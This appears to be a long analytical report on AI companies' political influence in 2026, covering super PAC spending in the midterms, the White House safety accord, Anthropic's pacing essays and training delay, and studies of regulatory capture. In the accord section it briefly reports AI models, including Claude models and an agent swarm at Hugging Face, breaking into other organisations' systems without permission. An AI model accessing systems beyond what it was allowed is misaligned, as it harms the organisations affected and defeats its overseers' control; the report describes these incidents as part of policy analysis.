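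Public First Action didn't need Anthropic's money to pay for advertisements. It had raised about $60 million from other donors by the end of June, and Koltai found that it gave its three super PACs about $24 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to one super PAC between April and June, the quarter of Bores's primary. But these figures don't show how much Public First Action would have spent on education without Anthropic.

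The gifts may allow more election spending under tax law. A 501(c)(4) can't make election work its primary activity, which lawyers often interpret to mean that it must spend just under half its money on elections at most. On that reading, each extra $1 million spent on education lets the group spend up to about $1 million more on elections, if other donors supply the money.

The condition stops Anthropic's own money from buying campaign advertisements, but the gifts could still have affected elections. The group's budget plans from before February 2026 would be much better evidence of whether they did. Amodei's personal $1 million was not kept separate from campaign spending in this way, since he gave it to a super PAC. Sledge names him as a donor to the network in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

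### The race in New York's 12th District

In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress because of his AI bill, the RAISE Act. Bores asked voters who didn't want "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy" to donate, Newsio (2025) reported. After Hochul weakened the bill, Leading the Future supported the law but kept campaigning against Bores. According to CNBC, the group objected largely to the stronger version he had pushed for.

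By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, more than on any other primary candidate. About $8 million of that came from Leading the Future, which opposed him. Other super PACs that favour AI rules also supported him, so some totals are higher. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts spending at $19 million for him and $8 million against, which means his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

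Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you".

Leading the Future's money probably did not decide the race. Lasher was the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network attacked him. Calvin campaigns for AI regulation, so he has a reason to stress this. The attacks may have made Bores better known, but the much larger sum spent to support him would have done so too.

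Bores's defeat did nothing for Leading the Future if it wanted fewer supporters of AI regulation in Congress. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Dean Ball, then about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, suggested it was not crazy to think the network should have backed Bores.

A more plausible aim was to influence other politicians. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that both networks were mainly sending a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). On that view, Leading the Future wanted legislators who wrote strict AI bills to expect expensive attacks, and Public First wanted them to expect help.

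Both sides could claim to have sent that message. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the RAISE Act, answered that only losers need to spin. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, which suggests that the network didn't consider the campaign a success. It is much harder to tell whether the campaign frightened any legislators out of writing bills, because such decisions leave no record.

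### Advertisements that rarely mention AI

Voters often had no way of knowing that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. For the research group Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an advertisement in Utah praising the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran advertisements that supported or criticised Trump, depending on the audience.

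Advertising on issues other than AI is an ordinary campaign tactic, since a super PAC will talk about whatever moves voters. The public opinion firm Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, as Rogelberg reported. But the tactic makes the election results weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy, because someone who voted for Gober because an advertisement called him a MAGA warrior did not endorse federal preemption.

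The super PACs' spending on advertisements that left AI out did little to draw attention to the debate on AI policy, which was Anthropic's stated reason for giving to Public First Action. Anthropic can answer that its money was for public education and not for these advertisements.

### What each network hides

Leading the Future names its donors but has concealed the final recipients of much of its money. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A super PAC must report whom it pays, but if it pays a new company with no public record, and that company pays the firms that make and place the advertisements, outsiders see only the first payment. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond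 to The Intercept's request for comment.

Public First's super PACs report receiving about $24 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose who gave it the money. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors.

Hidden donors are a bigger problem than hidden payments for judging a company's politics. An AI company could give millions to either nonprofit while saying nothing in public, and neither the ally test nor the consistency test would detect the donation. Hidden payments mainly make it harder to check how a network spends its money and whether it follows the law.

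### The general election

Both networks had strong records in the primaries. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two had yet to compete, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. But Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. A network that backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 19 victories even if its spending has no effect.

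The networks became much more cautious in the general election. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on contested races, but only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, Sledge found. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election in all, mostly on safe seats. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win does little to change who sits in Congress, but it can earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on AI bills.

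Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and fear losing their jobs to AI. That would explain why the networks avoided close races, where an opponent could make the money an issue. In South Carolina's Senate race, Annie Andrews, a Democrat, called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, more than the industry spent on any other competitive general election race, and she lost.

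Over the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed in the general election won. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost.

### What the results can show

The evidence is thin for Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. If all 17 of its races had been coin tosses, Public First would have had about a 31% chance of winning ten or more, so its record looks much like luck. The races weren't coin tosses, though, and a fair judgement would need to account for each candidate's chances before the spending.

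The national swing towards Democrats makes it even harder to tell how much either network's spending contributed to its Democrats' wins or its Republicans' losses. Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First funded them, which suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than their AI donors.

Public anger about AI showed in votes on data centres. Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to them helped shape important races. But voters who oppose a nearby data centre may be worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and may have no view on safety audits. Anthropic and OpenAI both need data centres, so a vote against them is hardly a victory for either company.

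The results show that spending on this scale couldn't guarantee a win. Graham lost despite Leading the Future's support, and Bores lost despite more than $18 million spent to support him. Before election day, Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The networks may still influence Congress through the candidates they supported in safe seats, and the first real evidence of that will be how those members vote on AI bills in 2027.

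### Whether the networks match the companies' statements

OpenAI does poorly on the ally test, though not as badly as its critics suggest. Its president is one of Leading the Future's main donors, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the group. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future want a national framework that overrides state laws. But OpenAI began supporting stricter rules in 2026, including yearly audits, while Leading the Future was still attacking the legislator Bores for having wanted a stricter bill. OpenAI didn't publicly distance itself from the group until around June, about seven months after the attack began. Carson credits pressure from his own side, which is plausible but unproven.

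Anthropic's election spending fits its stated positions. Public First supports transparency rules and export controls on chips, and opposes federal override of state laws without stronger safeguards in return, as Anthropic says it does. Amodei's personal gift supports the same aims. Brockman's gift is a reason to doubt how closely OpenAI's statements match its leaders' politics, so it is fair to count Amodei's in Anthropic's favour.

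Passing the test shows that Anthropic's allies agree with it, but doesn't show that its motives are good. Citation Needed notes that some critics argue Anthropic promotes policies that would help its business. The $40 million in gifts was not a great sacrifice either, at about 0.3% of the company's yearly revenue as of February 2026. Anthropic wrote that the rules it supports would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and its record on SB 53 and in Illinois is better evidence for that than its donations are.

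### The case against both networks

The Campaign Legal Center objects to industry money whichever side it supports. It argues that when a few companies and investors dominate the debate over their own regulation, they drown out everyone else, including academics and the people whose jobs are at risk. It wants stronger disclosure rules and, eventually, an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. This objection applies even if Anthropic is sincere, because voters who favour AI safety rules might still not want an AI company deciding which candidates can afford to campaign for those rules.

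Public First responds that its supporters can't safely stop spending while Leading the Future continues. Anthropic pointed to the "vast resources" already going to groups that oppose safeguards. When Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, Carson promised that no official who backs AI safeguards would "stand alone". If Public First had stayed out of New York, Bores would have faced $8 million in attacks with far less money behind him, and other legislators might have concluded that writing an AI bill wasn't worth the risk.

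This spending has the same structure as the race between developers described earlier. Each side would prefer that neither spent, but stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage. Each side also blames the other for starting. Public First's founders created it to counter Leading the Future, while Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's work on state laws. As in the developers' race, a binding rule such as a limit on donations would help both sides, but the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United makes such limits very hard to pass.

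Groups can also oppose Leading the Future without money from AI companies. Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC backed by tech workers, supports strict safety rules and workers' rights. According to Axios, it had nearly $400,000 in July, when Leading the Future had about $31 million. A group that small could not have matched the attack on Bores, so the argument against one side giving up AI company money while the other keeps spending is fairly strong. But that argument does not justify keeping donors anonymous. Public First Action could name all its donors and keep what it has already raised, though some might give less in future.

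## The White House accord and the call to slow down

In autumn 2026, while the two election networks were spending on the midterms, leaders of several frontier AI companies said that their industry was moving too fast. Less than three weeks later, six companies signed a set of safety promises with President Trump, who told them to police themselves.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei calls for slower AI development; Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agree |
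| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| The same week | A Republican senator's objection stops an AI safety bill |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed training its next model |
| 3 December | The White House gives dates for carrying out the accord |
| 31 December | Companies must have safety teams and outside auditors |

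### The first essay and its supporters

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could turn the entire internet into a network of hijacked computers.

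The essay came days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

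Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. The same day, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, made a more specific request for a national law that requires testing of frontier models and lets the government block unsafe ones. This was a stronger position than the company took in June, when it listed several ways to stop a dangerous release without choosing any.

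*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all agreed that the pace should slow. Agreeing with an essay does not commit anyone to act on it, though, and some of them had other reasons to agree. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, and OpenAI was under investigation in California.

OpenAI's actions are better evidence than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted. Altman promised to give outside evaluators access too, and the company had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic had itself gone back and forth on whether it was worthwhile to slow down alone.

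### What the six companies promised

Five chief executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of checks:

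1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** that independently assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

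The company therefore chooses everyone who checks it. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them or send them to a regulator. Illinois's audit law, by comparison, bars financial ties between auditor and developer and makes the developer publish a summary.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Ordinary law still offers a little protection, because customers or investors could sue a company that falsely told them an auditor had approved its controls. But a company that quietly hired a lenient auditor would probably be safe from such a suit.

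The accord's first two layers also depend on executives listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. The third layer is probably the most valuable, because an outside auditor might have pressed the companies to fix such problems sooner.

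Signing the accord required little change from the companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, writes that the six companies already followed several of the practices. She adds that their guardrails don't always work, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Every signatory took on the same duties, and none could use the accord to burden a competitor.

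Google and Meta do poorly on the ally test here. Less than four months earlier, a trade association they both belong to had asked the governor of Illinois to veto mandatory audits, partly because nobody had set standards for them. No standards appeared over the summer, yet both companies then promised in the accord to hire auditors. The obvious difference is that only the Illinois law has penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation.

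On 3 December the White House made the promises somewhat firmer. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will at least be able to ask in January whether each company has an auditor. But the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

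### The promises of 2023

The Biden White House had tried something similar in July 2023, when it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems can and can't do. Other companies joined later, including Apple in July 2024.

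| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Testing of models before release | Audit of the company's controls |
| Role of the board | None | A committee oversees the work |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limits and uses of models | None |
| Security of model weights | Specific promise | No specific promise |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The accord is stronger on management than the 2023 promises but weaker on openness. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a report it promised in 2023, but only the company and its auditor will know what an audit under the accord found.

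In 2024 federal agencies turned some of the 2023 promises into more detailed guidance, which was also voluntary. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), they published frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI and advice on preventing misuse of models. Congress never made the commitments law, and the Trump administration dismantled much of Biden's safety policy in 2025.

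Some of the promises now appear in state and European law. California makes large AI providers mark generated images, audio and video, and the AI Act makes developers of the riskiest models test them. But in November 2026, more than three years after Anthropic promised to invest in protecting its model weights, Amodei gave the need to protect them better as a main reason for delaying its next model. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic broke its promise, since losing the models had become much more dangerous, but it shows that a promise to "invest" in security specifies very little.

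### Whether promises replace laws

Critics argue that voluntary commitments forestall legislation. Legislators usually act on AI after something has alarmed the public. A signed promise lets politicians claim that they have dealt with the problem, and by the time anyone can tell whether the companies kept their word, the alarm has faded. This argument holds only if a law would have passed had the companies promised nothing.

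Two of the premises describe September 2026 quite well. The public was alarmed, and the White House used the accord to claim success. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei disagreed with that reading that day, telling reporters the accord was only "a start".

The last premise is much weaker, because Congress was stuck before anyone signed. Two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then tried and failed to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid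 debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

The accord can't have caused the stall, which came before it, though some senators may have held back because they knew a White House deal was coming. The accord may have made it easier for a Republican to block an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that same week, but nobody has shown that it had any effect. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill.

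The companies' own requests are better evidence that they sometimes want promises to replace law. In 2025 OpenAI twice proposed voluntary agreements in place of binding state rules. Three European governments had earlier backed codes of conduct instead of binding duties.

These attempts mostly failed, and the 2023 commitments didn't stop California's legislature from passing SB 1047 thirteen months later. So voluntary promises seem unlikely to stop a legislature that wants to act. They matter more in Congress, where bills are harder to pass and opponents need only an excuse to wait.

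### Whether promises prepare the way for laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments think such commitments build practices that a law can later require. A legislator can mandate audits more easily if auditors exist and companies have shown that audits are feasible. The accord's signatories left room for this, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

SB 53, which mostly made existing practice compulsory, is the best case for this view. But California dropped the requirement for audits, which companies weren't yet doing, and kept only what they already did, such as publishing safety frameworks. If laws follow voluntary practice, companies partly decide how strict the law will be by choosing what to do voluntarily.

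By contrast, Illinois made audits compulsory in July 2026, before the six companies promised them in September. The promise may have been easy to make because a law was going to require audits of the large developers anyway. The accord could still help Illinois, whose first audits aren't due until 2028, because a year of practice would give auditors experience and produce some working standards. Deutscher mentions that a start-up, AIUC, had already released an audit framework with input from AI companies. The framework would save time, but it also lets the companies influence the standards they will have to meet.

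Amodei calls his version of this argument the "Race to the Top". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that competitors then take more interest in those practices. The promise about outside evaluators partly supports his theory, because Altman matched it almost at once. Amodei also claims that the accord recommended similar steps. That reading is generous, because a company can satisfy the accord with an auditor who has far less access than an employee.

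Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the capabilities race to lead the race on safety, and so encourages its competitors to speed up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks the "top" in the safety race is far too low. Whether the strategy does more good than harm therefore depends on how much safety competitors gain by copying Anthropic's practices, which nobody has measured.

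### What Anthropic asked for and what it did alone

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
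- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block both the release of a model and its training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

Amodei wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Nearly all of these requests would add duties, so Anthropic clearly passes the amendment test. They also go further than Anthropic's June terms, especially in letting the government stop training. The essay fits what Amodei told reporters about the accord, so Anthropic also does well on consistency.

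Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It began working with embedded evaluators and paused some model launches. It delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each model that "advances the frontier" for research on more capable ones.

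Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted on LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, the delay would use up almost half of its lead.

The effect on the world looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI may develop, forecasts that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's other research continues, so the later training run can start with better methods.

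Waiting periods do more in the same model, because they slow the feedback from each model to the next.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The second row is also based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The forecasters want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so they have some motive to call his delay inadequate. But they praise the waiting period, which suggests they weren't simply looking for small numbers.

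The two estimates are compatible because a six-week delay can erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly delaying dangerous AI. As in the race game described earlier, holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage, which would explain why Anthropic asks the government to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone but adopts only 14 days itself. The delay is better evidence of the company's willingness to make a sacrifice than of any direct benefit to the public.

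Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland expects the necessary safety research to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research now and negotiate an international deal. If Lifland is right, Amodei's proposals are too weak to achieve their stated purpose, however sincerely he makes them, but they could help substantially if safety needs only an extra year or two, as Amodei seems to assume.

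### Who gains if everyone slows down

Within hours of the first essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, about an earlier Amodei essay, Saanya Ojha writes that she believes he is earnest but points out that Anthropic benefits if people think frontier AI is too dangerous for "two people in a garage".

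The companies could gain from a slowdown even if it didn't keep new competitors out. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to win customers from each other, and each ends up with half the market. If both agree to train half as much, each saves $5 billion and keeps its market share. Their customers get worse models than they would have had, and the public gains nothing in return unless the slower pace prevents some harm.

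Competition law is a problem for any voluntary slowdown that companies agree on together. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges have been reluctant to accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended as a way to prevent shoddy and dangerous work. A company can lawfully delay a model on its own, but six companies that agreed on a common delay would risk lawsuits from the federal government, states or customers.

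Some safety proposals depend on this kind of agreement. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when a model fails. The accord's signatories avoided the antitrust issue by not promising a common pace. They did agree to meet regularly to update safety standards, which is usually lawful, but the meetings could become a legal risk if executives discussed launch dates. Trump's signature doesn't protect them, because a president can't exempt companies from antitrust law by approving their plans.

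A statute would solve the legal problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies wouldn't need an agreement, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a statute. A law-abiding company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would therefore ask government to set the pace, as Amodei did, but so would a group of companies that wanted legal cover for spending less on competition.

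Anthropic applies its own wait only to models that advance the frontier, and the proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. Such a rule would slow the leading developer most and let others catch up, the opposite of what a company trying to protect its lead would want. Embedded evaluators, audits and full liability would also cost the largest companies money, although they could afford it more easily than others.

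Palihapitiya has a stronger point about open models. A developer can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A government with the power to block risky releases would therefore probably block open ones more often. Meta, Chinese developers and start-ups that rely on free models could lose from that, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, could gain. These possible effects are a reason for lawmakers to hear from open-model developers before they write the standard, and for the "well-defined administrative process" that Amodei says should govern such decisions. They don't make the power a bad idea, because the inability to recall a faulty model is a real danger.

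### The timing of Anthropic's share sale

Amodei published his first essay about two months before Anthropic's public offering and his second 11 days after it. Basu reports that a leaked draft of the prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of candour, because companies list every serious risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

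A sceptic could argue that both essays were marketing, that the first presented Anthropic's products as powerful enough to frighten their maker, and that the company withheld news of a costly training delay until investors had bought their shares. But calling for slower progress is an unlikely way to sell shares in a company whose value depends on rapid progress. Securities rules also limit what executives may say during an offering, which could explain why the details came later.

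The dates alone can't settle this. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" decided on the delay, which began in November, the month of the sale. Board minutes showing when the company decided would be much better evidence, as would a comparison with what Anthropic told investors about its training plans in the final prospectus.

OpenAI's timing is also hard to interpret. On the day of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so delaying the offering didn't mean it had stopped raising money.

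Anthropic's delay ends in January at the earliest, and Amodei has said the company will extend it if necessary. An extension would be stronger evidence of his sincerity than the original six-week delay, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who would see a competitor pull ahead.

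## How researchers measure industry influence across many documents

Anyone who judges AI companies by a few bills can choose the bills that suit their argument. To try to avoid this, several research teams have studied many interviews, news articles or government submissions at once. Their work provides good evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but much weaker evidence of whether any company changed a particular rule.

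### What experts notice

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Of the 17 interviews, two were with people who had worked in Congress, five with researchers, and ten with staff of think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation. The team did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a company that builds general-purpose models.

Experts named agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy (such as private meetings with legislators) in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Interviews are a sensible way to study agenda-setting in particular, because when a company persuades lawmakers never to consider an idea, there is no amendment for researchers to find.

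The counts show how many experts mentioned each kind of influence, but not how much it achieved. The interviewer also showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which probably raised some of the numbers. The results also go out of date quickly. Only four experts called donations and gifts important when interviewed, but by 2026 the industry had put more than $180 million into election groups.

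The experts disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 goals between them. Most did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition. One former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they have little more to spend while competitors must catch up. That would describe SB 53 well, but it is one person's theory about motives, offered more than a year before the law passed.

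### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can enable regulatory capture, from lobbying to hyping technology, and coded 100 news articles for them, finding 249 instances. They also recorded the arguments used to justify these actions. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

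The choice of articles strongly affected the results. The team took 25 from a collection researchers shared in a private discussion forum and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around four events: the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Neither figure shows how often companies lobby, since most private meetings never become news.

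Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they settled on a final list, which is normal procedure, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

More seriously, the scheme has no way to record influence that helped the public. It defines lobbying as communication meant to influence decisions, whatever the company wants, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and a trade association's request for a veto in Illinois both count as instances of a capture mechanism. The only alternative label is "No capture", which the team gave to 11 articles. The 249 instances therefore can't show that AI companies mostly harm the public interest, because the scheme could not have produced the opposite result. Birhane and colleagues call their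 work descriptive and say they make no finding about what caused regulatory outcomes.

Could any coding scheme return the verdict "influence in the public interest"? The definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use leaves room for it, because it requires a bad outcome as well as industry influence. A fairer scheme would ask coders to answer three questions separately:

1. Did the company ask for a stronger or a weaker duty?
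2. Did the law change as it asked, and is there evidence that the request was the reason?
3. Did the public gain, by a standard that the researchers chose before they looked?

Researchers could hide the company's name so that coders don't treat a letter differently because it came from Meta or Anthropic. Careful readers should usually agree on the first question, and documents can sometimes settle the second. The answer to the third depends on the standard used. Because the interviews included 14 goals, coders could probably give only a conditional verdict, such as "in the public interest, if the main goal is to prevent catastrophes".

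### What companies tell the government

Companies' submissions to government are better evidence of what they want than news reports are, because the companies write the submissions themselves. The White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025 and published 10,068 of them. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) uses a language model to sort them all by type of author and by "worldview", such as "safety advocate" or "accelerationist", and adds a close human reading of 45.

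The model discarded 485 comments as vague or off-topic. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". That last group included individuals, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, therefore counted as civil society alongside civil rights groups. The totals can't show what campaigners wanted, although the close reading separates campaigners from industry.

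The worldview labels need similar care. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 85% of them, but both can make the same mistake. IBM is grouped with the "responsible AI advocates", yet it preferred voluntary assessments to mandatory outside audits. The label reflects how a company talks about AI more than how binding it wants the rules to be.

The close reading is still useful because the companies were answering the same request at the same time. Carvão and colleagues found that the industry agreed on American leadership in AI but was divided on regulation. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly wanted to move fast with few restrictions. Anthropic was unusual in asking for mandatory testing where there was evidence that models posed serious national security risks. The companies stated these positions before the plan came out, so the positions can't show influence on it, but they make later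 changes easier to see, such as OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in 2026.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. One fear about AI policy is "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers found little sign of it in the comments. Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals, and comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length.

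Citation counts can't detect information capture that works by withholding information, such as a test result that a company never releases. Wei and colleagues report that companies usually control what policymakers know in this way. The citation study's "business" group also covers far more than frontier AI companies, and the team left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, anyone applying the ally test should read the associations' comments as closely as the companies' own.

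Companies were a minority of the commenters who relied heavily on their own research. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and these 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. The study can't show whether any of this evidence persuaded a regulator, because many of the proposals had not led to regulation and the team had no outcome to compare.

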